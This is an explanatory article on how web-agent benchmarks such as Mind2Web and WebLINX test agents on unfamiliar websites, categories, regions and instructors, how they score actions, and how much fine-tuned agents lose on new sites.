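# Out-of-distribution tests for web agents: new websites, categories and regions, and users who cannot see the screen

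## What is a web agent, and what counts as unfamiliar to one?

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a browser to carry out a person's instructions. To book a restaurant table, for example, it opens a booking site, fills in the date and number of guests, picks a time and confirms. Some web agents are built into a browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, while others are separate programs that control an ordinary browser. In both cases, a large language model chooses the actions and conventional software carries them out.

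No developer can train an agent on every website, so an agent in use will regularly encounter pages it wasn't trained on. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built the collection of recorded tasks in *Mind2Web* on the premise that a general agent has to work on sites, and whole kinds of site, that are new to it. Test designers check for this by training the agent on some websites, testing it on others, and comparing the result with its score on familiar sites.

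### One cycle of a web agent's work

Suppose a person types "Book a table for two at Lucia's on Friday at 7 pm." At every step, in the scheme of Deng and colleagues, the agent receives that instruction, the current page and a list of its own earlier actions. It then chooses an element of the page and an operation to perform on it, which can be clicking, typing or selecting an option. Typing and selecting also need a value. For the restaurant, the agent might first select "2" in the "Guests" menu, then type Friday's date in the date field. The browser performs each action, the page changes, and the agent reads the new page before it chooses again. The new page might show, for example, that Lucia's has only 6.30 and 8.15 left. The loop runs until the agent issues an action that declares the task complete, as Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) describe in *WebGym*, a large training environment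 for web agents. Tasks in Mind2Web take 7.3 actions on average.

In Mind2Web the user states the whole task at the start. *WEBLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) instead records conversations in which one person, the instructor, gives instructions by chat and another, the navigator, controls the browser. An agent in the navigator's place can therefore also send messages, for instance to ask whether 6.30 would do. Research software now supports both arrangements. The interface in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) gives the agent the goal or the chat so far, the open tabs, the page and, after a failed action, the error message.

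An agent can receive a page in several forms. The most complete is the Document Object Model, or DOM, the tree of elements (buttons, fields, text) that a browser builds from the page's code. It is also bulky, averaging 1,135 elements per page in Mind2Web, and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls the raw DOM impractical for realistic web applications.

The browser derives a second tree from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive software. This accessibility tree records each element's name, description, role and state, according to Mozilla's *Accessibility tree*. The guests menu at Lucia's might appear there as a collapsed list named "Guests". *WebArena* (2023), a suite of tasks on replica websites, offers the accessibility tree as a more compact view that keeps most of the page's structure. The tree's quality depends on the site's markup, and many sites do not fully meet accessibility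 guidelines. An unlabelled button may reach the agent without a usable name.

A screenshot avoids that problem because it shows what a person would see. But it leaves out whatever the page is not displaying, such as the time slots inside a closed menu, as *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) points out. Many designs combine a screenshot with one of the trees.

The choice of view also determines how the agent specifies where to act. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that with a text view, the surrounding software attaches an identifier to each element, and the language model names the identifier of the one it wants in its reply. With a screenshot, the model gives the screen coordinates at which to click or type.

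What counts as unfamiliar also depends on how the agent reads the page. A redesign that changes a page's look more than its code is a larger change for an agent that works from screenshots. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an imitation encyclopedia, news site and shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, with the same tasks and content. They ran one model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, on all six designs without any training on the benchmark. Its success rate differed between the best and worst designs by 7.4 percentage points when it read the page's code, 8.1 points when it used the accessibility tree, and 18.8 points when it used screenshots with a label on each element.

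### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution test uses examples from the same websites and kinds of task as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training data in a chosen respect, such as the website. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new material, puts the distinction in terms of probability. Write x for everything the agent receives (instruction, page, earlier actions) and y for the correct next action. The data then follow a distribution

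p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x),

where p(x) says how often each situation occurs and p(y | x) says which action is right in it. If both factors are the same in training and test, the test is in-distribution. If either differs, it is out-of-distribution.

A new restaurant site mostly changes p(x). The pages look different, but the agent should still pick the slot the user asked for. The correct action for a given page can also change. "04/05" in a date field means 4 May in Britain and 5 April in the United States, so if nothing on the page indicates the country, the same entry can be right on one site and wrong on another.

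Whether a test is in-distribution depends on how its designers divide their data. Suppose a dataset has 40 demonstrations, ten on each of four websites, and each records the pages and actions as a person books a table. The researchers want half for training and half for testing. If they split the 40 demonstrations at random, each website will contribute about five to each half, and the chance that any website ends up entirely in one half is below 1 in 500. If they assign whole websites instead, no website can appear in both halves.

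| Website | Random split (training / test) | Split by website (training / test) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 4 | 10 / 0 |
| B | 5 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| C | 4 / 6 | 0 / 10 |
| D | 5 / 5 | 0 / 10 |

An agent that had memorised where each site keeps its "Find a table" button could do well under the random split, because it has practised on all four sites. Under the split by website, it would have nothing to recall for C and D. The random split is a fair test of new bookings on known sites, but its score is misleading when read as a forecast for new sites. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, uses the term "group leakage" for related records that appear in both training and test data, and advises suspicion whenever the split does not match the prediction people want to make.

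*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured this error for software that sorts purchase records into spending categories, by comparing a random split with one that kept identical items together. Random splitting overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points in all 24 comparisons that involved trained models working from the words of the record. These moderate errors are only a rough guide to web agents, because two pages from one website usually share a layout as well as some of their words.

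Researchers still use both kinds of split for agents, by task and by website. *CORE* (2026) divided the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a benchmark for agents that see the page, into training and test sets in a ratio of 7 to 3. The split balanced the difficulty of the tasks but did not separate websites. Lù and colleagues count only three websites in VisualWebArena, so this split tests agents on new tasks on websites they already know. Bai and colleagues split by website. They assembled 1,167 test tasks, each from a different site, and removed every task on those sites from the training data.

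### Four ways for a booking to become unfamiliar

WebLINX has separate test splits for four things that can differ between training and use: the website, its category, the region, and whether the instructor can see the screen. Each split tests for a different shortcut that an agent might have learned.

An agent that relies on a remembered layout can fail on a new website. For example, an agent trained on sites A and B may have to book on site C, where the steps are much the same but the buttons have different names and positions. Ishmam and Marino produced this failure in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest of six website designs. It then succeeded on 23.0% of tasks in that design but only 9.7% in the design that represents today's web, although the tasks and content were identical. Without fine-tuning, the same model succeeded on 18.8%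 of tasks in the modern design, so training on the old design had made it worse on the modern one. Fine-tuning on five designs together raised success on the sixth to 29.7%, from 23.0% without fine-tuning. This suggests that narrow training caused the failure, though the five designs also supplied several times as many demonstrations.

Testing an agent on a new category of website can show whether it relies on a familiar procedure. An agent that has booked many restaurant tables may have learned to enter the number of guests, the date and the time, then confirm. A dental practice might instead ask for the reason for the visit, whether the patient is new, and which dentist they prefer. The restaurant routine fails here even if the agent finds every button. Lù and colleagues explain what their category split tests with a similar example, in which an agent that knows restaurants has to book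 a medical appointment.

When the region changes, an agent may wrongly apply the conventions of the old one. These include date order, the format of telephone numbers and postcodes, the currency, and the way people look for a service. Some booking sites in WebLINX serve a single region, such as the British National Health Service's page for finding a dentist and a directory of vets in Ontario.

The last change is to the person instructing the agent, while the website stays the same. An instructor who can see the screen can correct the agent as it works, for example by saying "no, Friday, you've picked Saturday", but one who cannot see it has to rely on the agent's reports. An agent trained on sessions where the instructor was watching may depend on those corrections in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal. The instructions also differ. An instructor looking at a flight search can ask for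 a particular filter, such as the one for Japan Airlines, because it is on the page. Lù and colleagues note that an instructor who cannot see the page would not make that request unless they were using a screen reader.

### Measuring the loss

Two simple figures summarise how an agent fares on unfamiliar material. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. The retained share is the out-of-distribution score divided by the in-distribution score. For an agent that scores 40 on familiar websites and 30 on new ones:

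- generalisation gap: 40 − 30 = 10 points
- retained share: 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, or 75%

The gap and the retained share can rank agents differently, and neither means much without the underlying scores. An agent that scores 15 and 5 has the same 10-point gap but retains only a third of its performance. An agent that scores 4 and 3 has a gap of one point and retains 75%, but its scores are too low for it to be useful.

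A gap also does not prove by itself that the agent relied on what it had memorised, because the unfamiliar material may be harder. The TimeWarp results allow a partial check. The model fine-tuned on the oldest design scored 23.0% on that design and 9.7% on the modern one, a gap of 13.3 points and a retained share of 42%. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 22.0% and 18.8% on them, a gap of 3.2 points and a retained share of 85%. The modern design was already somewhat harder for this model, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap after fine-tuning.

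### Fine-tuned models, zero-shot models and the meaning of "unseen"

That comparison is between a fine-tuned model and a zero-shot one. Both start from a model pretrained on a very large body of general text and often images. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the task, here from a suite's training split. A zero-shot model gets no such training and no worked examples in its prompt. Few-shot prompting falls between the two, as when Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three worked examples in the prompt.

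A split's labels mean different things for fine-tuned and zero-shot models. If developers fine-tune an agent on restaurant sites A and B, then C is unseen in the sense that it is not on the list of training sites, which anyone can check. A zero-shot model does not use the suite's training split, so it has not been trained on any of the four sites as part of the suite. If it does better on A than on C, the cause must be the difficulty of the sites, chance, or something in its pretraining data.

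The last possibility is hard to rule out, because developers often do not publish their models' training data. The 2022 review uses the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers assume that the test differs from the training data but do not, or cannot, check. The assumption can be wrong. In image recognition, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, that a web-scale training set already held millions of sketches and paintings, which tests had treated as unfamiliar.

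Fine-tuning does not remove this uncertainty, because the fine-tuned model was also pretrained, but it allows a cleaner comparison of the same model before and after training on data that researchers control. Bai and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an openly available model that reads screenshots, on 1,167 tasks from websites excluded from training. It succeeded on 26.2% of them before training in WebGym and 42.9% afterwards. The model's pretraining was the same in both tests, so the 16.7-point gain came from training on other websites.

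## How do Mind2Web and WebLINX build their test splits?

Mind2Web and WebLINX divide demonstrations recorded on real websites into a training split and several test splits. Both evaluate agents offline, so a score measures how closely an agent's choices match those of the person in the recording.

### The splits in Mind2Web

Mind2Web contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Deng and colleagues began with five subject areas (travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information), which they call top-level domains. They divided these into 31 secondary domains and chose three to five websites for each, guided by a ranking of the most popular US sites.

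Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, proposed the tasks and then demonstrated them. Each worker saw ten sample tasks that ChatGPT had written for the website as inspiration, but was not allowed to copy them. The researchers stopped offering a website once it had about 20 tasks. They checked every demonstration, discarded 61 of the original 2,411 and edited the task descriptions of 390 others.

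Mind2Web's recordings are tidier than ordinary browsing. Workers practised each task first, closing pop-up windows and clearing CAPTCHAs before the recording began. When a click would have had real consequences, such as making an appointment, the recording tool logged the click without carrying it out. An agent tested on an unfamiliar website in Mind2Web therefore sees new pages but seldom an unexpected pop-up.

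The splits come from three successive cuts:

1. Deng and colleagues set aside everything in the information and service domains, 912 tasks in all, as the Cross-Domain split.
2. From the three remaining domains they set aside a group of whole websites, with 177 tasks, as the Cross-Website split.
3. Of the 1,261 tasks still left, they drew 20% at random, or 252 tasks, as the Cross-Task split. The other 1,009 tasks form the training split.

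Cross-Task is the in-distribution test, because the agent has trained on other tasks from the same websites. Cross-Website uses new websites, but the agent has trained on others in the same domain and may have seen similar tasks. Cross-Domain uses domains from which the agent has seen no websites or tasks.

The number of websites in each split is less clear. Deng and colleagues report 73 websites for training and another 73 for Cross-Domain. These sets cannot overlap, but their total of 146 exceeds the 137 websites in the collection. The description of Cross-Website is also ambiguous: "10 websites from each remaining top-level domain" would make 30, but the intended total may have been ten.

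A later release of the data, Multimodal-Mind2Web, resolves most of this ambiguity. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced this cleaned version, which pairs each page's code with a screenshot. The paper's text repeats the ambiguous wording, but its table of statistics lists 73 websites for training, ten in total for Cross-Website and 53 for Cross-Domain. If the training and Cross-Website figures also hold for the original data, Cross-Domain originally had 137 − 73 − 10 = 54 websites, one more than in the cleaned version.

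The number of tasks per website supports this reading. Mind2Web averages about 17 tasks per website, just under the researchers' limit of about 20. Cross-Website would have 17.7 tasks per website if it had 10 websites, but only 5.9 if it had 30. Cross-Domain would have 16.9 with 54 websites and 12.5 with 73.

| Split | What is new to the agent | Tasks, Mind2Web | Tasks, Multimodal-Mind2Web | Websites, Multimodal-Mind2Web |
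|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | 1,009 | 1,009 | 73 |
| Cross-Task | The task | 252 | 177 | 64 |
| Cross-Website | The website | 177 | 142 | 10 |
| Cross-Domain | The top-level domain | 912 | 694 | 53 |

For Multimodal-Mind2Web, the cleaned version, people checked that each page rendered properly and that the element needed for the next action was visible. The test splits shrank from 1,341 tasks to 1,013, so scores on the two versions cover different sets of tasks. The number 177 may also cause confusion because it is the size of Cross-Website in one version and of Cross-Task in the other.

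Ohio State University's OSU NLP Group, which maintains Mind2Web, offers the training split as an ordinary download but distributes the original test splits separately to reduce the risk of leakage.

### The splits in WebLINX

WebLINX has 2,337 demonstrations, about as many as Mind2Web, but they are much longer, averaging 43 turns. A turn is one chat message or one browser action. Lù and colleagues had eight trained annotators from a data-labelling company work in pairs, as instructor and navigator, while a browser extension recorded the pages and actions. The annotators could start from a list of recommended websites or go to any other site that suited the task. Some demonstrations cover a single short task, and others cover several in a row.

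The 155 websites fall into eight categories, such as booking and shopping, and 50 subcategories, such as restaurants and grocery shops. Each website also has one of 15 geographic labels. Most of the sites, including large services such as Amazon and Gmail, are labeled "International".

| Split | Rule | Demonstrations | Turns for training or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN | Data for training the agent | 969 | 24,418 |
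| VALID | Familiar settings, for tuning the training process | 100 | 1,717 |
| TEST-IID | Familiar settings, for the in-distribution test | 100 | 1,846 |
| TEST-WEB | New websites from familiar subcategories | 211 | 4,184 |
| TEST-CAT | New subcategories within the same categories | 223 | 4,979 |
| TEST-GEO | Geographic locations absent from TRAIN | 290 | 6,141 |
| TEST-VIS | The instructor cannot see the screen | 444 | 7,725 |

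The last column leaves out turns that only give the agent context, such as the instructor's messages. TEST-VIS has the most demonstrations of any test split, but they are the shortest, averaging 36 turns compared with 45 in TRAIN.

Despite its name, TEST-CAT does not hold out whole categories, so it tests a narrower change than Mind2Web's Cross-Domain split, which holds out two of the five top-level domains. The closest equivalent would be a split that held out some of Mind2Web's 31 secondary domains, but Mind2Web does not include one.

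Lù and colleagues automatically chose the subcategories with the fewest demonstrations for TEST-CAT. Thirteen of its 16 subcategories have no demonstrations in TRAIN, but chatbots, transport and encyclopedias appear in 178, 314 and 56 training demonstrations, respectively. One likely reason for this overlap is that a demonstration can span several websites. For instance, a conversation that begins on an unfamiliar geography site and continues in ChatGPT counts towards both subcategories.

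By the same counts, the other splits differ in how well they isolate the change they are named for. TEST-WEB does this well, because every subcategory in it also occurs in TRAIN. TEST-GEO sometimes changes the kind of website as well as the region. It has 25 demonstrations on medical booking sites, 30 on grocery shops, 27 on government sites and 14 on sites for social events, and TRAIN has none of these. TEST-VIS differs from TRAIN in its mix of tasks as well as in what the instructor can see. Transport sites appear in 57% of its demonstrations, compared with 32% in TRAIN.

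Researchers often combine the four out-of-distribution splits into a single figure, TEST-OOD. McGill NLP's *Leaderboard*, the public ranking of agents on WebLINX, describes it as an average over the four splits, so it can hide a weakness on one of them. In the release by Lù and colleagues, the file labelled simply "test" is TEST-IID, so a researcher who loads it without checking will measure performance on familiar websites only.

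### How Mind2Web scores a step

At each step, the agent receives the recorded page and the actions the worker took up to that point. If the agent chose the wrong menu at step 2, it still starts step 3 from the page that the right menu produced. Each step is therefore a separate test, unaffected by earlier mistakes.

Deng and colleagues calculate four measures. The first, element accuracy, is 1 if the agent chose an acceptable element and 0 if it did not. Several elements can be acceptable, because clicking a button usually has the same effect as clicking the words printed on it. The researchers find the nearest clickable element that contains the one in the recording (often the recorded element itself), then accept it and every visible element inside its borders. They checked by hand 100 cases in which this rule had picked out a larger element than the recorded one, and found that it worked.

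The second measure, operation F1, compares the words of the predicted operation with those of the recorded one. It combines precision, the share of predicted words that are correct, with recall, the share of recorded words that the agent predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the worker typed "Friday" and the agent predicts typing "Friday evening". The operation itself counts as a word, so the agent has predicted three words, two of them correct, and has included both recorded words. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. A click has no value to type, so its score is either 1 or 0.

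Step success requires both the element and the operation to be correct, so the "Friday evening" step fails despite its F1 of 0.8. Task success requires every step to succeed, which is harder in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete only about 48% of seven-step tasks (0.9⁷).

Mind2Web averages its three single-step measures over the steps of each task and then over the tasks, so short tasks count as much as long ones. Suppose an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task and five steps right in a ten-step task. Its step success rate is the average of 100% and 50%, which is 75%, although it got only seven of the 12 steps right.

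To make pages manageable, Mind2Web removes elements that are invisible or carry little meaning before the agent receives them. This roughly halves the average page, to 580 elements. In the training data, the trimmed page kept the correct element 94.7% of the time, so at roughly one step in 20 the agent has no correct element to choose.

### How WebLINX scores a turn

WebLINX gives partial credit so that a prediction isn't marked wrong just because the agent phrased a message slightly differently or picked an overlapping element. It records 13 types of action, called intents, and scores five: clicking, submitting a form, typing text, loading a web address and sending a message. Agents also learn to scroll and to change the value of a menu, but WebLINX doesn't score those turns because scrolling is hard to evaluate reliably and menu changes do not occur in every split.

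Intent match is 1 if the agent chose the right type of action and 0 if it didn't. A turn with an intent match of 0 scores 0. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the rest of the action matches the recording.

For elements, the measure is intersection over union, or IoU. Every element occupies a rectangle on the page, called its bounding box. IoU is the area that the predicted and recorded boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

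IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

Intersection over union is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. An agent cannot score 1 by picking a much larger element that contains the right one, because the union is then much larger than the overlap.

WebLINX scores messages and typed text with chrF, an F1 score calculated on runs of one to six characters instead of whole words. It splits web addresses into the site's name and the parts between the slashes, and calculates F1 on those pieces. If the recorded address consists of Lucia's site name, "book" and "friday", and the agent's address stops after "book", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is again 0.8.

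| Type of action | Score for the turn |
|---|---|
| Click or submit | intent match × IoU |
| Send a message | intent match × chrF |
| Load an address | intent match × URL F1 |
| Type text | intent match × IoU × chrF |

Two invented turns from the booking at Lucia's show how this works. In the first, the instructor has asked for the 8.15 slot. The recorded navigator clicks the "8.15" button, which is 100 pixels wide and 40 high. The agent instead clicks the button's text label, which is 60 pixels wide and 20 high.

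- Intent match: both actions are clicks, so 1.
- Overlap: the label lies entirely inside the button, so 60 × 20 = 1,200 square pixels.
- Union: the button contains the label, so 100 × 40 = 4,000 square pixels.
- Score for the turn: 1 × 1,200 ÷ 4,000 = 0.30.

In a browser, clicking the label would normally do the same thing as clicking the button. Mind2Web accepts the label as part of the button, so choosing it would count as a complete success. This difference in scoring matters particularly for agents that give screen coordinates. WebLINX converts coordinates into the smallest element at that point, so an agent that aims at the middle of the button could be treated as choosing the label and score 0.30. An agent that chose the neighbouring 6.30 button would score 0 in both suites.

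In the second turn, the recorded navigator types "Friday" into a field that is 200 pixels wide and 30 high. The agent chooses a slightly larger frame around the field, 200 by 40 pixels, and types "Monday". The intent matches, and the IoU is 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.75. For chrF, the two words have to be broken into runs of characters:

| Length of run | Runs in each word | Runs in common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
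| 1 | 6 | d, a, y | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | da, ay | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | day | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | none | 0 |

Because the words are equally long, precision equals recall in every row, and chrF is the average of the six shares, 1.15 ÷ 6 = 0.19. The turn scores 1 × 0.75 × 0.19 = 0.14. The agent has entered the wrong day but still gets some credit because the names of the days end in the same letters. In Mind2Web, this prediction would have an operation F1 of 0.5 because typing is the right operation, but the step would fail.

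The overall score is the average over all turns in the split. For these two turns, it is (0.30 + 0.14) ÷ 2 = 0.22, or 22 on the 100-point scale that Lù and colleagues use. Averaging by turn gives long demonstrations more weight than short ones, unlike Mind2Web's average by task. McGill NLP's leaderboard also reports separate averages for intent match, elements and text. Here the intent match is 100%, the element score is the average of 0.30 and 0.75, and the text score comes from the typing turn alone.

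An overall score of 22 therefore does not mean that the agent got 22% of turns right. In this example, it made one harmless choice and one real mistake. In Mind2Web, a generalisation gap in step success rate means that the agent got fewer steps completely right on new websites. In WebLINX, the score can also fall because the agent chose elements that fitted less closely or worded its messages less like the annotators did.

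Scores from different versions of WebLINX are not comparable either. In version 1.1, which works with the BrowserGym software, Lù and colleagues removed a small number of demonstrations and also began scoring actions on browser tabs. They ask researchers to label results from this version separately.

### Why WebLINX has no task success rate

Task success is a meaningful metric in Mind2Web because each task's goal is fixed before the first step. A worker wrote the task description, and the researchers checked that it matched the recorded actions and made the starting and ending points consistent across tasks.

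A WebLINX conversation has no such description. The instructor might begin with "Can you find a table at Lucia's for Friday?" After learning that only 6.30 and 8.15 are free, they choose 8.15, then ask the navigator to add the dinner to a calendar and email the details to a friend. Nobody could have stated the final goal at the start, because part of it depended on what the navigator found and the instructor thought of another part later. The demonstration ends when the instructor decides to stop. Lù and colleagues therefore consider task success unsuitable for WebLINX and score individual turns instead, as is common in dialogue systems research.

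The recorded instructor also cannot respond to the agent. If the agent asks whether the friends would like to sit outside, a question the human navigator never asked, the next message in the recording may be "8.15, please". Measuring success over a whole conversation would require a human or simulated instructor who could reply to what the agent said and judge whether the final result was what they wanted.

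## How much do agents lose on websites absent from training?

In the first results on both suites, the best fine-tuned agents kept about three quarters of their score on new websites. The strongest agent that Deng and colleagues tested on Mind2Web in 2023 got 52.0% of steps right on websites it had trained on (Cross-Task) and 38.9% on new ones (Cross-Website). That is a generalisation gap of 13.1 points and a retained share of 75%. Newer models have long surpassed these agents, but researchers still use the figures for comparison.

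### Where MindAct loses on Mind2Web

The agent was MindAct, built around Flan-T5-XL, an open language model from Google with about three billion parameters. A trimmed page in Mind2Web still has some 580 elements, which is too much text for the model to read at every step. MindAct therefore works in two stages:

1. A small model called DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, ranks the elements. It reads the task, the earlier actions and a short description of one element, and scores how well that element fits the next step. It does this for every element on the page and passes on the 50 with the highest scores.
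2. Flan-T5-XL chooses among the 50 by answering multiple-choice questions. Each question offers up to five elements and a "none" option. The elements it picks go into new questions, until only one is left or the model has rejected them all. It also writes the operation, with any value to type or select.

For the table at Lucia's, the ranker might keep the "Guests" menu, the date field and 48 other elements. Flan-T5-XL then has to choose the menu and output the action of selecting "2".

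Deng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the training split, so either could fail on a new website. The ranker held up fairly well. Its 50 candidates included the right element at 88.9% of steps on Cross-Task and 85.3% on Cross-Website. Element accuracy for the whole agent fell much further, from 55.1% to 42.0%. Dividing accuracy by recall gives a rough estimate of how often Flan-T5-XL chose correctly when the right element was available:

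- Cross-Task: 55.1 ÷ 88.9 = 62%
- Cross-Website: 42.0 ÷ 85.3 = 49%

If Flan-T5-XL had still chosen correctly 62% of the time on new websites, element accuracy would have been 0.62 × 85.3 = 52.9%. The ranker therefore accounts for about two of the 13 points lost, and Flan-T5-XL's choice among the candidates accounts for the other 11.

Larger models did not clearly narrow the gap in step success between websites seen in training and new ones. The gap was 11.5 points with the base version of Flan-T5, 15.0 with the large version and 13.1 with XL, although the two larger versions scored higher than the base on both kinds of website. Random variation in how MindAct groups the candidates cannot explain the gap either. Over five runs with different random groupings, the XL version averaged 51.9% on websites seen in training and 39.5% on new ones, with standard deviations below one point.

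### The loss on WebLINX

Lù and colleagues found a similar loss in 2024. One of their strongest agents was LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the WebLINX training split.

| Measure | TEST-IID | TEST-WEB | All four out-of-distribution splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 37.1 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Intent match | 87.7 | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| Elements | 35.9 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
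| Text | 37.4 | 28.7 | 26.6 |

On TEST-WEB, which covers new websites alone, the agent retained 73% of its overall score. It retained 68% on the pooled tests, which also cover new subcategories, new regions and instructors who cannot see the screen. In both cases the agent still picked the right type of action on more than 80% of turns, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong element or the wrong words.

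The overall scores look low partly because people do not reach 100 on this measure either. Lù and colleagues asked three annotators to predict the next action at 134 turns from the validation split. They compared each prediction with the closest of the other people's actions, and the annotators averaged 46.6, while LLaMA-2-13B scored 31.5 by the same method.

In WebLINX, unlike in Mind2Web, most of the loss in choosing elements could come from the ranker, which gives the agent only ten candidates. Those ten included the right element at 74.3% of turns on familiar websites but 52.8% on TEST-WEB. The ranker thus retained 71% of its recall, close to the 67% of its element score that LLaMA-2-13B retained. The shorter list is a likely reason, since an element that slips from eighth place to twentieth on an unfamiliar page stays among MindAct's 50 candidates but drops out of a list of ten. Replacing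 the ranker with DeBERTa, retrained on WebLINX, did not help much, as recall still fell from 76.9% to 54.7%.

A stronger model's advantage also shrank on new websites. LLaMA-2-13B beat a fine-tuned Flan-T5 with three billion parameters by 6.0 points on TEST-IID but by only 1.9 points on TEST-WEB.

McGill-NLP later made *Llama-3-8B-Web* by fine-tuning a newer Meta model on 24,000 examples from WebLINX. The agent leads the group's public ranking. It scored 28.8 over the four out-of-distribution splits, 3.6 points more than LLaMA-2-13B but still well below the 37.1 that LLaMA-2-13B reached on familiar websites. Neither the model's page nor the ranking gives a TEST-IID score for the newer agent, so it may have improved specifically on new websites or on all websites.

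### Are the new websites simply harder?

Models not fine-tuned on the suite serve as a control for how hard each split is. If their scores also drop on the new websites, those websites are probably harder.

GPT-3.5, which Deng and colleagues did not fine-tune, scored 17.4% on Cross-Task and 16.2% on Cross-Website, a relative drop of 7%. If difficulty had reduced MindAct's score in the same proportion, it would have fallen from 52.0% to 48.4%, but it fell to 38.9%. On this estimate, harder websites account for 3.6 points of MindAct's 13.1-point drop and unfamiliarity for the other 9.5.

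Results on WebLINX are similar. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4T (GPT-4 Turbo) scored 12.2 on TEST-IID and 10.7 over the four out-of-distribution splits. It kept 88% of its score, compared with 68% for the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B.

However, these comparisons are between different models. Four models appear in the results both with and without fine-tuning, which should give a cleaner control, but the results differ from model to model.

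| Suite and model | Fine-tuned on the suite? | Familiar websites | New websites | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, Flan-T5-XL | Yes | 52.0 | 38.9 | 75% |
| Mind2Web, Flan-T5-XL | No | 10.8 | 7.8 | 72% |
| WebLINX, LLaMA-2-7B | Yes | 38.1 | 25.8 | 68% |
| WebLINX, LLaMA-2-7B | No | 5.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| WebLINX, LLaMA-2-13B | Yes | 37.1 | 27.0 | 73% |
| WebLINX, LLaMA-2-13B | No | 5.6 | 5.2 | 93% |
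| WebLINX, GPT-3.5 | Yes | 30.9 | 23.2 | 75% |
| WebLINX, GPT-3.5 | No | 10.4 | 8.4 | 81% |

(The WebLINX figures for new websites are from TEST-WEB, and its retained shares are calculated from unrounded scores.)

The LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both lost a larger share of their scores on unseen websites after fine-tuning than before, which supports the view that familiarity matters. The difference is small for GPT-3.5. Flan-T5-XL lost a slightly larger share before fine-tuning than after, so if losses are compared proportionally, difficulty would explain its whole gap.

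The results are more consistent in points. Fine-tuning raised Flan-T5-XL by 41.2 points on familiar websites and 31.1 on new ones. The gains were 32.8 and 21.4 points for LLaMA-2-7B, 31.5 and 21.8 for LLaMA-2-13B, and 20.5 and 14.8 for GPT-3.5. For each model, the gain on new websites was roughly 65% to 75% of the gain on familiar ones. Familiarity would produce this pattern, but the new websites might also be harder, and training might help less on harder websites. It is reasonable to treat familiarity as a substantial cause of the gap, but these figures can't establish its exact share.

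Very low scores are a particular problem for this kind of control because an agent that fails nearly everywhere for some other reason can't score much lower on a new website. On Mind2Web, GPT-3.5 often chose the "none" option on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page, a mistake it could make on any site. On WebLINX, GPT-4T picked the right type of action at only 43% of turns on both TEST-IID and TEST-WEB, so more than half of its turns scored zero whichever element it chose. MindAct's scores are also very low when measured by whole tasks. Its success rates were similar, at 5.2% on Cross-Task and 5.1% on Cross-Website, but they represent only 13 and 9 completed tasks.

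The control also involves some training. On both suites, the models without fine-tuning received their candidate elements from a ranker that the researchers had trained on that suite, so the ranker may have caused some of the drop in their scores.

GPT-4, another possible control on Mind2Web, scored higher, at 36.2% on familiar websites and 30.1% on new ones. To save money, Deng and colleagues ran it on only 50 tasks from each split, and the Cross-Website sample was harder than the full split. MindAct with Flan-T5-XL scored 33.3% on those 50 tasks, compared with 38.9% on all 177. A fair comparison therefore uses the same samples, on which MindAct fell from 47.9% to 33.3%, retaining 70% of its score, while GPT-4 retained 83%. GPT-4 trailed MindAct by 11.7 points on familiar websites but only 3.2 points on new ones, which also suggests that MindAct benefited from familiarity. The size of that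 benefit is very uncertain, though, because sampling 50 tasks can move MindAct's score by 5.6 points.

### What goes wrong on a new website

Scores on loading web addresses are the most direct sign that a fine-tuned agent had memorised something. At turns where the navigator loaded an address, LLaMA-2-13B scored 77.4 on TEST-IID but 39.1 on TEST-WEB. GPT-4T, which was not fine-tuned, rose from 18.9 to 38.2, so the new addresses were probably not harder to work out. Fine-tuning seems to have taught LLaMA-2-13B the addresses of the training websites. The evidence is weak because, judging by the percentages, TEST-IID had only about 30 such turns.

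Deng and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the variety of website designs and ways of interacting with them. A language model may have learned in pretraining that booking a table requires a date and a number of guests. But most steps take place on the page itself, where the model still has to find out which control sets the number and whether the date comes first.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, provide a breakdown by type of operation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to choose among numbered boxes drawn around the elements in a screenshot. These are the step success rates of the version with four billion parameters:

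| Operation | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 48.5% | 45.8% | −2.7 |
| Type | 36.1% | 24.2% | −11.9 |
| Select from a menu | 32.2% | 14.8% | −17.4 |

Performance on clicks hardly dropped. Typing and selecting account for about half of the total drop, though they make up only a fifth of the Cross-Website steps.

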